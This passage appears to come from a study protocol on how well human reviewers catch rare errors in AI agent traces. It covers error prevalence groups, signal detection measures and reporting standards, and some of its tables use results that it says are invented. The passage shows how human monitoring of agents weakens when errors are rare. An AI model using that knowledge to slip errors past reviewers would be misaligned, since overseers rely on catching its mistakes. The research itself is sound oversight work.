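The instructions define an error as anything that would lead the user to a wrong purchase, booking or belief about the facts they asked for. They also give the true error rate, for example "about one in 50 of these results is wrong". Otherwise, people in the 2% group could not know the rate, because they see no errors before the critical one. Participants get no feedback until the end, as in many offices. Caruso and colleagues recommend matching the feedback to the setting a study is meant to represent, so a study of programs that crash immediately should give feedback after every task.

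Participants are paid by the hour, up to five minutes per task, so they gain nothing by rushing. A bonus for accuracy would encourage people in the 2% group to approve everything. Busy employees may still be tempted to hurry, so the study may overstate how well people catch errors at work.

For each task, people answer "error" or "fine", rate their confidence on a three-point scale, and mark either the faulty step or the step they checked most closely. They can change their last answer during the next task, and the researchers record both versions because some misses may be slips like those Fleck and Mitroff found. The software logs the time spent and whether the person opened the screenshot that reveals the error. These records can help explain a miss, but they cannot replace the hit rate, because Dissanayake and colleagues found that activity and confidence were poor guides to detection.

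The main comparison is between the 50% and 2% groups. If the 50% group performs like the participants in the third Magentic-UI study, the 2% group could produce several different patterns:

| What rarity changes | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 8% | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Criterion, by 0.75 | 26% | 1.6% | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Sensitivity only | 26% | 26% | 0 | 0.6 |
| People read only half of each trace | 27% | 4% | 1.1 | 1.2 |

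Hits alone could not distinguish the last three patterns. False alarms would distinguish a change of criterion from a loss of sensitivity, and the logs would help identify people who stopped reading early.

Zloteanu and Vuorre recommend deciding in advance, on theoretical or practical grounds, which effects are too small to matter. Here the researchers could treat a rise in c of less than 0.2 as negligible. If the whole 95% interval for the rise lies above 0.2 and false alarms have fallen, they can conclude that the criterion shifted. If the whole interval lies below 0.2, they can rule out a shift large enough to matter. The 10% group should fall between the other two.

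With 120 critical errors per group, the margin of error would be about 0.18 for the change in c and 0.35 for the change in d′, before accounting for variation between people and between errors. That is precise enough to confirm a shift of 0.75 in c. A finding of no shift would be only just conclusive, and the study could not rule out a modest loss of sensitivity.

### What to report

Other researchers can reuse a study only if it states its conditions and counts. Caruso and colleagues, whose meta-analysis suffered from missing data, ask for results from every trial. For the 2% group in this protocol, a full report would contain entries like these, with invented results:

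| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Prevalence per unit | One of 50 tasks (2%), or one of about 1,500 steps |
| Source of the errors | Made by the agent and selected by the researchers |
| What people were told | The true error rate and the definition of an error |
| Feedback | None until the end of the study |
| Hits | 31 of 120 critical errors (26%), 27 of them with the right step marked |
| False alarms | 48 of 3,000 correct tasks (1.6%) |
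| Sensitivity and criterion | d′ = 1.5 and c = 1.4, with intervals, the zROC slope and any correction for extreme rates |
| Review time | Median of 3.1 minutes for approved tasks and 4.4 minutes for rejected ones |
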